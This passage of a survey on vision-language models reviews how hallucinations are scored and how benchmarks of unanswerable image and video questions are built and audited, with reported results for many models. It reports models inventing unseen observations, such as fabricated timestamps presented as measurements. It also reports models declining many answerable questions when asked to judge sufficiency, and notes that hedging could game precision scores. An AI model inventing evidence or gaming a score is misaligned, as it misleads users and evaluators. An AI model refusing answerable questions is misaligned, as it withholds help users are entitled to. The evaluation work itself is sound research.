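The annotation guidelines mostly use examples to distinguish errors from acceptable inferences. "This is a beach in Thailand" is an error if the beach could be anywhere in the tropics, but "This is a street in Paris" is acceptable if the Eiffel Tower is in the background. "The man is a teacher" is an error unless the picture makes it very clear, for instance by showing him in front of a class. Annotators should even accept the causal claim that a man is sad because he lost his job if his face and posture look sad and the picture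 shows a termination notice and office belongings being put into a box.

Even with these guidelines, annotators often disagreed about whether a reply contained any hallucination. Their agreement was 0.41 on randomly chosen model replies and 0.57 on the human-written ones, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. For one reply about a black sheep, one annotator marked four short phrases and another marked the whole text. The prompt for the study's automatic judge defines hallucinations somewhat differently, as statements that contradict the image, although one of its categories also covers unsupported actions. This difference may explain some of the judge's disagreements with the annotators.

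The main schemes treat undetermined claims as follows:

| Scheme | A claim with no visible clue | A reasonable inference from a visible clue |
|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues, training | Error | Error, unless one can point to the thing itself |
| Ye and colleagues, evaluation | Error | Accepted |
| Mickus and colleagues, annotators | Error | Accepted |
| Ji and colleagues, training | Ignored unless the rubric covers it | Ignored unless the rubric covers it |
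| Ji and colleagues, ranking | Mild error | No separate rule |
| Liu and colleagues | Ignored unless on the checklist | Ignored unless on the checklist |

Two of the teams use one policy in training and another in testing. Ji and colleagues ignore most unverifiable claims in training but penalise them in testing. For testing, Ye and colleagues relax the pointing test they use in training, so that a claim also passes if a person could point to visible evidence that justifies it. "The people are waiting in line" passes if they form a queue towards a counter. "They are a family" and "the person is thinking about leaving" still fail without unusually strong evidence. Comparing precision scores from different papers therefore means little unless the papers treat these claims the same way.

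### One caption scored three ways

Suppose a model describes the bus stop photograph like this: "A woman is holding an open red umbrella. There is a paper cup of coffee on the bench. The pavement is wet from recent rain, and she is waiting for her husband." The caption makes eight claims. The table shows their scores under three policies: counting every undetermined claim as an error, leaving undetermined claims out of the count, and accepting undetermined claims only if they follow reasonably from something visible.

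| Claim | Verdict | Count as errors | Leave out | Allow inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She is holding an umbrella | Supported | Right | Right | Right |
| The umbrella is red | Supported | Right | Right | Right |
| The umbrella is open | Contradicted | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| A paper cup is on the bench | Supported | Right | Right | Right |
| The cup holds coffee | Undetermined | Wrong | – | Wrong |
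| The pavement is wet | Supported | Right | Right | Right |
| It has rained recently | Undetermined, with a visible clue | Wrong | – | Right |
| She is waiting for her husband | Undetermined | Wrong | – | Wrong |
| **Precision** | | **4/8 = 50%** | **4/5 = 80%** | **5/8 = 62.5%** |

The same caption has a precision of 50% under the strict policy, which counts undetermined claims as errors, and 80% if those claims are left out. Leaving them out has the strangest consequences, because the caption could also include the husband's name, his job and the reason he is late, all invented, and its precision would still be 80%. Under the strict policy, those three additions would lower it to 4 out of 11, or 36%.

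CHAIR would flag no errors in this caption. The woman, the umbrella, the cup and the bench are all in the photograph. If CHAIR's word list includes "husband" under "person", that word passes too, because the photograph contains a person.

Suppose an annotator's checklist has ten facts: the woman, the umbrella, its red colour, the fact that it is closed, the bench, the paper cup, the cup's lid, the wet pavement, the timetable and the sticker. The caption gets six of these right and one wrong, and leaves out the lid, the timetable and the sticker. By CAPEval's formulas, its coverage is 70% and its precision is 6 out of 7, or 86%. Ordinary recall, which credits only correct matches, would be 60%. The coffee, the rain and the husband don't affect any of these figures. Precision is higher than the 80% in the table only because the annotator divided the visible facts more finely, so the first step,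 splitting, also affects the score.

### Hedged claims

Mickus and colleagues call expressions of uncertainty desirable and tell annotators not to mark the hedging words themselves, but annotators must still judge the hedged claim. "It looks like a beach in Thailand" therefore contains the same error as the plain statement. The bus stop caption's 50% would also stay the same if the model had written "a paper cup, perhaps of coffee".

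Hsu and colleagues class a hedged object as mentioned but not asserted. Applying this convention to whole claims removes the coffee from the count and raises strict precision from 4 out of 8 to 4 out of 7, or 57%. They acknowledge that this is a convention, since "possibly a bird" can also be read as a weak claim. Human annotators agreed least with GPT-4o's labels on hedges, at 82.6% compared with 98.9% for negations.

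Each rule has a weakness. If the underlying claim counts in full, expressing uncertainty doesn't improve a model's score. If hedged claims don't count, a model can avoid every penalty by hedging. Suppose the caption said that the umbrella was perhaps open, the cup perhaps held coffee, it had perhaps rained and the woman was perhaps waiting for her husband. Only the four supported claims would count, and precision would be 100%, even though the image clearly shows that the umbrella is closed.

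### The case against strict literalism

One argument for looser scoring is that strict literalism makes descriptions less useful. Someone who can't see a photograph may care more that people are queueing, or that the woman in white is a bride, than about each body's position and each garment's colour. Scoring that credits only things one can point to does little to encourage a model to mention the queue or the wedding. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their training reward may undervalue reasonable inferences that draw on world knowledge. Such inferences are credited mainly if the reference caption includes them.

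A description can mark an inference as an inference and name the clue behind it, as in "The pavement is wet, so it has probably rained." A checker can then test both the clue and the step from the clue to the conclusion. "She may be waiting for her husband" fails despite the hedge because it offers no clue. "The umbrella may be open" fails because the picture shows it closed.

This rule allows useful inferences but stops models from getting a perfect score by hedging. It also means that the reader still knows the pavement is wet even if the inference is wrong. The rule doesn't settle how strong the evidence must be for "probably" rather than "possibly", which requires a way to score stated confidence.

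## How are unanswerable questions made, and how can they give themselves away?

To test whether a model abstains when it should, researchers need many questions that a picture doesn't answer. Some come from blind people who wanted to know the answers. Researchers made most of the others by taking a question that a picture does answer and making it unanswerable, for example by hiding part of the picture or changing a word in the question.

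Altering an item to make it unanswerable can leave a visible trace. If every unanswerable item in a test has a grey patch somewhere in the image, a model can get full marks by abstaining whenever there is a grey patch, without using the question. Researchers use the term "shortcut" for a cue in the question alone or the image alone that reveals whether the item is answerable. Answerability depends on the image and the question together, so neither should reveal it alone.

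### Real questions and mismatched ones

VizWiz, released in 2018, holds more than 30,000 questions that blind people asked about photographs they had taken. None was written to be unanswerable, but the photograph was often too poor to show what the person wanted to know. This makes VizWiz the closest of these sets to real use. However, Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2023) object in *UNK-VQA* that in many of its unanswerable items the picture has little to do with the question, which gives a model an easy cue. Blur could be another cue, if most of the blurred photographs are paired with unanswerable questions.

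Pairing a question with some other picture is much cheaper, and researchers have done it since at least 2016. It supplies one part of MM-UPD, a multiple-choice test that Miyai, Yang and colleagues introduced in *Unsolvable Problem Detection* (2024). They broke ordinary questions in three ways. For the bus stop photograph and "What is she holding?", the three would look like this:

- Absent answer: the options are a hat, a bag and a scarf.
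- Incompatible answers: the options are Monday, Tuesday and Friday.
- Incompatible image: the options are fine, but the picture shows an empty harbour.

Only the harbour makes the question unanswerable from the image. In the other two cases the photograph still shows an umbrella, and the problem is in the answer options. In *Dr. No*, a paper on steering models towards abstention, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) likewise consider the absent-answer case closer to checking a set of options than to judging an image.

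Moving a question to another photograph can make it unanswerable, but models notice this easily. *TUBench* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) took 50 unanswerable questions that people had written for particular photographs and paired them with other photographs. GPT-4o recognised 60% of them as unanswerable with the original photograph, 88% with a hand-picked similar one, and 98% with a random one. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, the best of the four models on the originals, the figures were 84%, 92% and 96%. If a question asks how large a television's screen is and the new photograph has no television, the model only has to notice that it is missing. The original photograph does show the television, so the model has to notice that nothing indicates the screen's size.

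### Altering the question or the picture

Guo and colleagues tried to make the mismatch subtle. They started from VQA v2, a large set of questions about everyday photographs, left out the yes/no questions, and applied one of five changes:

- replace a noun with a related one, such as "bridge" with "tunnel"
- negate the question
- replace the photograph with a similar one that lacks the things the question and answer mention
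- black out the relevant object
- cover the object with a patch copied from elsewhere in the picture

An odd-sounding question would give itself away, so they also ran the altered questions through GPT-2-Large, an early language model. If P(Q) is the probability that it gives the original question and P(Q′) the probability of the altered one, a question stayed in only if

$$\log P(Q) - \log P(Q') \le 0.4$$

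With natural logarithms, this means that the altered question had to be at least two-thirds as probable as the original.

More than 4,000 crowd workers then judged the results, with at least three judging each item. They found many of the altered items still answerable, including 311 of the 807 questions whose relevant object had been blacked out. A black patch in UNK-VQA is therefore a weak clue to the correct label.

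The main weakness is that the items may not test whether a model notices missing evidence. Workers' most common reason for calling a question unanswerable was that it was unclear, so a model may be reacting to muddled wording instead. Negation also produces questions with countless good answers. "What is the woman not holding?" would be answerable under the definition by Madhusudhan and colleagues, because the photograph supports the answer "a hat."

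The TUBench team relied more on people to make questions unanswerable. Of their 2,354 questions, which cover four kinds of image, 1,151 are unanswerable. For photographs, annotators followed categories taken from Davis. One photograph shows five people cutting a ribbon, and the question is whether all five are wearing black shoes, but three pairs are out of sight. For code, annotators cropped a screenshot so that a line was incomplete, left out the line that sets a variable, or added a random number. For geometry, they deleted a condition from the question, and for tables, they blanked a cell needed for the calculation.

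Hand-written questions about missing information are harder for models than mismatched questions, and some are harder than others. GPT-4o separated answerable from unanswerable questions about photographs 87.1% of the time when the picture gave no indication of the answer, but only 36.2% when the answer lay outside the frame. The models compared are from 2024, so these figures are now mainly of historical interest.

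To get enough training material, Chandu, Li and colleagues (2024) automated the process in *Certainly Uncertain* and produced about 178,000 questions. For part of the set, one program found and masked an object, a second filled the gap with plausible background, and GPT-4V wrote a question that could be answered from the original picture but not from the altered one. The altered picture looks more natural than one with a black patch over the object. But if the removed object was a spoon, the question "What is the spoon made of?" falsely assumes that the picture shows a spoon, and the label "I don't know" doesn't correct that assumption.

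Each program can also fail. One of the researchers checked about 6,000 of these test items and found roughly 1,200 invalid, for instance because the object meant to be removed was still there. They didn't check the training items in the same way, so a similar share of those may be wrong. They also tried painting out an irrelevant object in some pictures, so that retouching would no longer be a sign that the answer was "I don't know". Performance barely changed, and they dropped the idea, so retouching remains a possible cue.

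For the rest of the set, GPT-4 wrote questions from a detailed caption, without the picture. The photograph may therefore answer questions that the caption does not, as in the dataset that Do and colleagues re-examined.

Questions about documents can contain more realistic errors. *Benchmarking Visual LLMs Resilience to Unanswerable Questions on Visually Rich Documents* (Napolitano, Cagliero and Battiloro, 2026) presents VRD-UQA, which replaces names, dates, places or similar terms in a question with others of the same type from the same document. A question about 2009 might become one about 2011, which anyone could type by mistake. A language model smoothed the wording, and Gemini 2.5 Flash then checked every page for an answer.

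Only 593 of the 2,176 altered questions passed Gemini's check that they were unanswerable. Questions with one swap passed least often, at 24%, compared with 36% for those with three. A single swap often produces a question that the document happens to answer. People who reviewed Gemini's verdicts agreed with about 97% of them.

Napolitano and colleagues tested 12 models, giving them up to three pages at a time. The best model recognised about 60% of the questions as unanswerable on every page of the document. OpenAI's o3 did so for 24% of the questions from one source collection and 16% from the other, although its average accuracy on single pages was 66% and 74%. A mistake on one page of a long document is enough to fail the question. Models had the most trouble with terms that also appeared on the page they were given and with references to the document's structure, such as "table" in place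 of "figure". These scores include only unanswerable questions, so a model that replied "no answer" to everything would get 100%.

### What half an item gives away

In September 2026 He and Chen published an audit of three of these sets together with VAD-R, their own benchmark. For each item, they gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open VLM, either the question and any options without the picture, or the picture without the question. They recorded the model's internal state just before it would have begun its reply, and trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict from that state whether the item was answerable. They trained each probe on four-fifths of the items and tested it on the remaining fifth, rotating which fifth was held out, and repeated the whole procedure three times.

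On MM-UPD as a whole, the question-only probe was right 90.2% of the time. The parts of each set show where the cues are:

| Part of the set | What made items unanswerable | Question only | Image only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-UPD, absent answer | Correct option removed | 99.8% | 57.4% |
| MM-UPD, incompatible answers | Options that don't fit the question | 98.1% | 50.0% |
| MM-UPD, incompatible image | Another picture | 50.0% | 74.7% |
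| TUBench, tables | Needed cell blanked | 50.0% | 99.7% |
| TUBench, geometry | Condition deleted from the question | 77.2% | 50.0% |
| TUBench, photographs | People wrote new questions | 77.9% | 50.1% |
| TUBench, code | Code altered or cropped | 57.3% | 61.9% |
| UNK-VQA, all | Five changes, labelled afterwards | 54.0% | 52.6% |

The cue that a question is unanswerable is nearly always in whatever the makers altered. Answerable and unanswerable table questions use the same wording, but the blanked cells are almost enough to tell them apart. In TUBench, each photograph has questions of both kinds, so the cue is in the wording, which people seem to change when they are trying to make a question unanswerable.

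UNK-VQA's unanswerable questions are hard to detect from their wording, largely because UNK-VQA altered items first and labelled them afterwards. Both classes contain altered questions and pictures, so signs of tampering don't separate them. About 54.3% of the items are unanswerable, so always guessing "unanswerable" would do slightly better than the question-only probe. The probe's highest score on any one type of change, 61.5%, only matches that guess, because exactly 61.5% of items of that type are unanswerable.

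A high probe score shows that the picture or the text alone is enough to predict an item's label, so a model could do well on the test without comparing the two. This flaw is easy to see in the part of MM-UPD where the answer options don't fit the question, since a person wouldn't need the picture either to know that "Tuesday" is not something one holds. That part therefore measures little about vision.

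The score doesn't prove that the tested models use the cue. The probe learned from thousands of labelled examples, while a model taking the test normally has none. He et al. had already checked this for the tables in TUBench by blanking an irrelevant cell in the tables for 168 answerable questions. The models did about as well as they had with the untouched tables, so they were not abstaining at every blank. GPT-4 Turbo separated answerable from unanswerable table questions only 52% of the time, even though the cue was available. The greater danger is in training, where a model rewarded for abstaining on these tables could easily learn to react to the blank cell.

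A score near chance is also ambiguous. It shows only that one kind of probe found no cue in one model's internal state. Partly arbitrary labels would produce the same result, because no cue can predict them. He and Chen also tested five detection methods on UNK-VQA, giving a 3-billion-parameter model both the picture and the question, and the methods were right only 47% to 55% of the time. The items may be hard, or many of the labels may be doubtful, and the probe can't distinguish between the two.

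VAD-R scored 48.2% for questions and 47.6% for images. However, He and Chen had already used a question-only probe on the same Qwen model to discard predictable questions, so a low question score was expected. The audit also used only 300 VAD-R items, which gives a margin of error of roughly six points either way.

### Photographing the scene twice

Tripathi's VB deals with shortcuts by changing the scene instead of the image file. For each of its 100 families of items, Tripathi took a photograph, made one small physical change, such as moving an obstacle, stepping closer to a sign or bringing an object into the frame, and took it again. The camera position and the light stayed the same unless the family tested them. Both pictures are therefore ordinary photographs, with no retouching to detect.

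Each family also has two questions, the second of which reverses the claim in the first. A bus stop family could look like this:

| | Is the last departure readable? | Is the last departure unreadable? |
|---|---|---|
| Sticker on the timetable | No (base) | Yes (text change) |
| Sticker peeled off | Yes (image change) | No (both changes) |

The correct answer is "yes" when exactly one thing has changed from the base item, and "no" when neither or both have. Logicians call this pattern exclusive or (XOR). Each photograph therefore has one "yes" and one "no", and so does each question, so a probe given only the photograph or only the question could do no better than chance across the four items.

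VB also measures whether a model's answer changes when the evidence does. The flip rates count only families in which the model got the base item right:

$$\text{image flip rate} = \frac{\text{families with the base and image-change items both right}}{\text{families with the base item right}}$$

The text flip rate is calculated the same way, but with the text-change item instead of the image-change item. A model that answers from habit will fail here, because its habitual answer can't be right both before and after the change.

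Tripathi ran nine models between January and March 2026. The prompt offered three labels (visibly true, visibly false and abstain). The main results use the first three items in each family, 300 items in total.

| Model | Abstentions out of 300 | Accuracy when answering | Image flip rate | Text flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 80.4% | 65.9% | 87.1% |
| GPT-5 | 78 | 85.1% | 79.3% | 84.5% |
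| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18 | 68.4% | 57.0% | 67.1% |
| GPT-4o | 16 | 83.1% | 80.0% | 89.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18 | 79.4% | 74.3% | 89.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 30 | 58.9% | 50.7% | 49.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 25 | 61.8% | 42.4% | 64.4% |
| InternVL3-8B | 24 | 55.3% | 61.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 50 | 58.2% | 30.7% | 18.0% |

GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly tied for first on VB's composite score. Six of the nine models did better when the question was reversed than when the photograph was changed. Among the stronger models, this gap was clearest for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When it answered the base item correctly, it followed a change of wording 87% of the time but a change in the scene only 66% of the time. Qwen3-VL-8B did poorly on both. Its scores partly reflect a failure to follow instructions, because its output on 49 further items was not in the required format.

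The headline score leaves out the fourth item in each family, which undoes part of the design. Two of the remaining three items, including the reversed question, always have the answer "yes". A model that said "visibly true" every time would therefore be right on 200 of the 300 items, or 66.7%. Four of the nine models did worse than that on the questions they answered, and Claude Opus 4.5 did barely better. The flip rates are more informative, because a model that always said "yes" would get no base item right and would have no flip rate.

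VB contains items whose correct label is "abstain", but none of them are among the headline items that make up the main score. One, for example, asks whether "the correct mailbox" is identifiable when nothing in the photograph indicates which one is meant. All 78 of GPT-5's abstentions on the headline items were therefore on questions that the photographs settle. The headline results show how well models judge what is visible and how often they abstain unnecessarily, but not whether they abstain when they should.

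The sample is also small and local. The photographs come from student accommodation at New York University and the surrounding streets. GPT-4o has only 75 usable families. With that many, a flip rate of 80% has a margin of error of about nine points either way, so GPT-4o's lead over GPT-5 on changed photographs could be due to chance. Only seven families test what one person in a picture knows about another's view.

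### The offered option and the choice of checker

Whether test makers tell the model that it may decline can affect the results more than the pictures do. VB offers "abstain" as a label, TUBench offers "unanswerable", and the usual multiple-choice form of UNK-VQA includes an "Unanswerable" option. All three measure explicit judgement, or something close to it, whereas a person using an app normally asks a question without offering that option. Napolitano and colleagues found that telling models a question might have no answer significantly improved their detection of unanswerable questions.

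The wording around the option matters too. Hasanov and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.6, an older open model, on UNK-VQA with the "Unanswerable" option always available. It chose that option for 33.2% of the unanswerable questions. When they added an instruction to refuse if the evidence was insufficient, the figure rose to 93.8%, which would look like a success on its own, but accuracy on the answerable questions fell from 37.5% to 6.1%.

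MM-UPD guards against this by pairing each unanswerable question with its answerable original and giving credit only if the model abstains on the first and answers the second correctly. On the incompatible-image part, the same instruction raised correct abstention from 78.1% to 97.1%, but the paired score fell from 53.4% to 52.3%.

The other choice is who or what decides that a question is unanswerable, because details the checker misses can make the answer key wrong. Suppose the checker is a VLM that can't make out a small flag in the background, so it approves "Which country's flag is flying?" as unanswerable. A tested model from the same family may also miss the flag, abstain and be marked correct, while a model with better vision that names the right country is marked wrong.

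Napolitano and colleagues kept their Gemini checker out of the set of tested models for this reason. But Qwen models had described the figures and smoothed the altered questions, and they were also among the strongest models tested. It is unknown whether their role in preparing the questions helped their results. In VAD-R, Qwen models wrote, filtered and audited the questions, and were also among the models tested.

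Writing the questions doesn't guarantee a model an advantage in answering them. Chandu and colleagues found that GPT-4V could fail a question it had written. It asked what a person was holding in their right hand, which the picture didn't show, and later answered that it was a ski pole. Its instructions for writing the question were to produce something unanswerable, but it had no such hint when answering.

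VB's headline items don't need a model to check them, because the person who put the sticker on the timetable knows it is there. But somebody has to photograph every family, which is one reason VB has 100 families and CertainlyUncertain has 178,000 questions.

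## How often do models answer when the image cannot settle the question?

A VLM that hasn't been told it may decline usually answers, even when the image does not settle the question. Two benchmarks from August and September 2026 measured this with abstention recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. When the visual evidence was missing, abstention recall averaged between 11% and 16%. It rose sharply when the models were told they could say "I don't know" or were asked whether the image was sufficient.

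### Photographs that lack the answer

He and Chen built VAD-R from unedited photographs in a collection that pairs each picture with a long, detailed description. A large Qwen model wrote answerable and unanswerable questions about the pictures and gave its reasoning for each. A first quality check left 30,386 questions. The question-only probe then removed those whose wording revealed whether they were answerable, which left 8,357, including 4,066 unanswerable ones. A second Qwen model compared each unanswerable question with its photograph and approved 926. Adding the same number of answerable questions brought the total to 1,852, of which 300 are for testing.

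One item asks what number is on a distant blue billboard that is out of focus. Each unanswerable question carries at least one label for what is missing, and some carry several:

| Why the photograph can't settle the question | Share of the 926 unanswerable questions |
|---|---|
| The thing is too small or the resolution too low | 52.4% |
| Something blocks the view | 44.3% |
| The thing lies outside the frame | 11.4% |
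| The text is illegible | 11.1% |
| The thing isn't in the scene | 9.5% |
| The answer needs outside or non-visual information | 1.7% |

A human expert checked 100 of the test questions, both answerable and unanswerable. The expert confirmed 93 annotations, rejected six and found one borderline.

Eleven models were tested under both direct answering and explicit judgement, which here required a yes or no on whether the image was enough to answer the question. For direct answering, a separate model classified each reply by whether it declined to answer for lack of evidence.

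| Model | Direct: unanswerable questions declined | Direct: answerable questions attempted | Explicit: unanswerable questions recognised | Explicit: answerable questions recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 8 open models | 11.4% | 100.0% | 78.0% | 77.2% |
| Average of 3 closed models | 16.3% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 68.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.0% | 100.0% | 60.3% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 18.5% | 100.0% | 90.1% | 76.8% |
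| Qwen3.8-27B | 22.0% | 100.0% | 86.0% | 93.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 22.5% | 97.4% | 96.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.6% | 96.7% | 98.7% | 38.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11.9% | 100.0% | 89.4% | 90.1% |

When asked whether a question was answerable, the closed models rejected almost every unanswerable question, but also nearly a third of the answerable ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest abstention recall, largely because it answered "no" to most questions of either kind. GPT-5.4-mini had lower recall but distinguished the two kinds much better.

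Both figures matter because most questions people ask can be answered from their pictures. Suppose a user asks 100 questions and 90 of them can be answered this way. At the closed models' average rates, answering directly would produce about eight unsupported answers and two needless refusals. Acting on the model's explicit judgement instead would produce, on average, less than one unsupported answer but 28 needless refusals. Most users would probably find the second system worse, although someone reading medicine labels might not.

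The "attempted" column counts any answer, right or wrong. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the smallest model tested, attempted every answerable question, but only 30% of its replies across the whole test were fully correct. A reply to an unanswerable question was correct only if it declined to answer and named the missing evidence. Given how rarely the model declined, it must have got between 47% and 60% of the answerable questions right.

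These rates apply to difficult questions. The filtering was designed to keep unanswerable questions that sound like ordinary ones, so models would probably decline more often on a random sample. The wording of the judging prompt may also have affected the rates. A judge had to decide whether a reply was a refusal based on insufficient evidence in the image, and could read "there is no dog in the picture" as an answer instead. That ambiguity affects at most about a tenth of the unanswerable questions, so it can't explain abstention recall as low as 11%.

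### Videos that stop short of the answer

VAD-R has almost no questions about causes, intentions or future events. Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026), in *TRAPSBench*, tested one kind of hidden context, the outcome of a physical event. They used a physics simulator to make 1,404 matched pairs. One half of each pair is a video with a question that it answers. The other half differs in one respect that makes the question unanswerable:

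- In 202 pairs, something hides the outcome, for example a tunnel that conceals which of two balls is ahead.
- In 500 pairs, the video stops before a chaotic process finishes, such as dice tumbling down steps. Differences too small to see decide the result, so nobody can predict it from the part shown.
- In the remaining 702 pairs, the video stays the same but the question changes to one that it can't answer.

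The researchers tested 16 models with three prompts. The standard prompt told the model that it was part of a robot and that "accuracy and efficiency are both critical", but did not mention declining to answer. The second added an instruction to say "I don't know" instead of guessing when the evidence was insufficient. The third required a reason and a final answer in a structured format, and it usually changed abstention recall by only a few points. Three language models judged the replies by majority vote. A reply that expressed doubt but still committed to an answer counted as an answer.

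The table gives abstention recall under the standard prompt, then with permission to say "I don't know". The last column gives false abstention with that permission, averaged over the whole benchmark.

| Model | Outcome hidden | Video cut short | Whole benchmark | False abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44% → 76% | 43% → 81% | 49% → 78% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19% → 84% | 17% → 92% | 30% → 83% | 4% |
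| GPT-5 Pro | 11% → 83% | 12% → 54% | 18% → 64% | 2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 1% → 74% | 6% → 43% | 10% → 57% | 1% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% → 45% | 0% → 12% | 3% → 34% | 1% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 12% → 58% | 56% → 89% | 43% → 76% | 26% |

GPT-5 with high reasoning effort declined to answer 10% of the questions on the whole benchmark without permission to decline, and 57% with it. The change was larger for questions about hidden outcomes, where it went from almost never declining to declining about three times in four. Permission can't have changed its ability to recognise that the image lacked the answer, so most of its original answers did not come from failing to notice this. Pramono and colleagues, as well as He and Chen, also found that models' internal activations distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions much better than their replies do.

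Allowing abstention barely changed most models' results on the answerable videos. Their accuracy usually moved by no more than two points, and they wrongly declined at most about 5% of the questions. The main exception was Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model, which began declining about a quarter of the questions it should have answered.

Explicit judgement in VAD-R led to much more false abstention, averaging 23% for open models and 32% for closed ones. One possible reason is that a model with permission to decline still tries to answer, while a model asked for an explicit judgement only decides whether the evidence is sufficient. The materials also differ, as the answerable videos show the outcome, while the answerable photographs in VAD-R often require counting or reading fine detail. No experiment has tried both prompts on both benchmarks, so the cause is unclear.

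Permission also worked better for some gaps than for others. In an earlier round of testing, before correcting or removing 46 faulty pairs, the researchers compared 15 kinds of scene. In the three kinds with an obvious barrier, models declined 27.0% of the time under the standard prompt and 67.9% with permission. In the twelve with subtler gaps, the rates were 4.9% and 34.9%. When the question was whether a block would slide off a surface, no model declined under the standard prompt, and permission raised the average only to 3.8%. A visible barrier, like the lid on the paper cup, seems to help models detect that information is missing.

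Poor performance didn't make the models more cautious either. When the video showed how the coloured dice landed, they named the correct top face 25.5% of the time, compared with the 16.7% expected from guessing. When the video stopped too soon to show the result, they declined to answer only 6.1% of the dice questions.

### What the unsupported answers contain

Most of the unsupported answers described events that the video did not show. Pramono and colleagues took about 100 failures from each of six models and had another model classify them. Depending on the model tested, between 87% and 99% of the failures contained at least one invented observation. Two of the researchers labelled 100 of the failures without seeing the classifier's labels, and the classifier matched their judgements on invented observations 97% of the time.

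In one example, a wall completely hid an object's movement. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported that the object entered from the right after one second, touched the left wall at 3.2 seconds and bounced back. It then answered "yes", the object had reached the wall. The timestamps make this guess look like a measurement, so a user might be less likely to suspect it than a bare "yes".

At most 9% of the failed replies sampled from any model stated that the answer was impossible to determine but then gave one. The classifier missed some of these replies, so the true share may be higher.

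### Impossible wording is easier to notice

The 702 pairs with altered questions can be used to compare missing evidence with faulty wording. The table shows abstention recall averaged over all 16 models under the standard prompt.

| Why the question is unanswerable | Average abstention recall |
|---|---|
| Something hides the outcome | 14% |
| The video stops too soon | 15% |
| The question asks for a detail that even the full video can't show | 29% |
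| The question has an impossible premise | 50% |

Qwen3-VL Instruct correctly replied that a colour has no weight when asked "What is the weight of the red color?", a question with an impossible premise. But when asked where a ball would end up in a video that stopped too soon to show it, the model predicted that the seesaw would tilt towards the right-hand bin.

The 50% comes from the earlier round of testing, so it is only roughly comparable with the other three figures. In that round, the typical model declined to answer about four times as often when the question was faulty as when the visual evidence was missing. The ratio was largest for the chaotic scenes, where Gemini 3.1 Pro's was eight to one.

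The gap is much smaller when the altered question sounds sensible. In the corrected test, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 44.1% of questions about hidden outcomes and 40.8% of questions about details that the full video couldn't show. Absurdity is probably the easiest problem for models to detect, and they can detect it from the text alone. A test that relies on absurd questions will therefore overestimate how often a model declines a reasonable question that can't be answered from the image.

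### Reasoning has mixed effects

Some models write out a chain of reasoning before they reply, which gives them a chance to notice that evidence is missing. Pramono and colleagues compared versions of the same model family with more and less reasoning:

| Comparison | Standard prompt | With permission |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning off → on | 34% → 49% | 63% → 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low → default reasoning budget | 30% → 30% | 86% → 83% |
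| Qwen3-VL, Instruct → Thinking version | 38% → 29% | 66% → 74% |
| GPT-5, no reasoning → high effort | 12% → 10% | 66% → 57% |

Under the standard prompt, reasoning raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's abstention recall for hidden outcomes from 14% to 44%. On one video that ended before the outcome, the model without reasoning described a ball rolling into a blue bin, while the model with reasoning correctly answered that no ball was visible.

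Qwen3-VL's Thinking version declined to answer less often than its Instruct version under the standard prompt, but more often when the prompt allowed declining. In 24% of the sampled failures, the Thinking version's reasoning expressed doubt about the evidence, but it still gave a definite answer each time. This was the highest rate of any model examined. The two versions had different training, so reasoning may not be the only cause of the differences between them. The researchers suggest that models may decline less often when training rewards fluent, committed reasoning and doesn't penalise speculation, but they did not test this.

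### Does it matter what the question asks about?

None of these studies directly compares label questions, state questions and questions about hidden context, so the existing breakdowns are only indirect evidence of how the three differ. A fair comparison would require asking the same models all three kinds of question about the same photographs with the same prompt. For the bus stop photograph, the questions might be what brand the umbrella is, whether the lidded cup is full, and whom the woman is waiting for.

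He and Chen report results for four visual skills. Text reading mostly involves label questions, and attributes such as colour, material and condition are closer to states. The percentages below are abstention recall, averaged over their 11 models.

| Skill | Unanswerable test questions | Direct answering | Explicit judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 63 | 5% | 78% |
| Attributes | 42 | 8% | 79% |
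| Text and symbols | 21 | 18% | 96% |
| Location | 24 | 39% | 91% |

Counting was the worst category under direct answering, and no model declined to answer more than 13% of those questions. Results were similar for simulated videos of balls falling through pegs. Asked how many balls would reach a zone, models declined 1.3% of the time, and only 6.6% of the time when given permission to decline. A small number is always a plausible answer to a counting question, which may make a guess seem reasonable.

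Models did best on location questions, perhaps because "I can't see it" is a natural reply to a question about where something is. But the models differed widely. The four Qwen models declined 67% to 71% of these questions, while three older models declined none. Each skill has only 21 to 63 questions, so small differences in the table mean little. He and Chen don't report results by what was missing from the photograph, so the table can't show whether models handle blocked views better than tiny details.

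Zhu, Duan and colleagues, in *MoHoBench*, a test presented at a 2026 conference, included more questions about hidden context. Their 12,158 unanswerable questions about 2,334 images fall into four types. They report the share declined by type for five open models from the Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 series, on a sample of 1,000 questions:

| Type | Example | Declined |
|---|---|---|
| False premise | How do these elephants keep warm in the snowy tundra? (There is no snow.) | 66.6% |
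| Depends on outside context | Why are the elephants gathering near the water? | 30.4% |
| Vague | What colour is the thing behind them? | 12.2% |
| Subjective or philosophical | Does the photo evoke the interconnectedness of all living beings? | 3.5% |

The models rejected false premises more than twice as often as they declined questions that depend on outside context. The results for TUBench and for the impossible questions about simulated videos fit this pattern. On TUBench, models were better at detecting that a television was missing than that the image gave no clue to its size. All three results suggest that models correct an obviously wrong question more readily than they decline a sensible one that has no visible answer.

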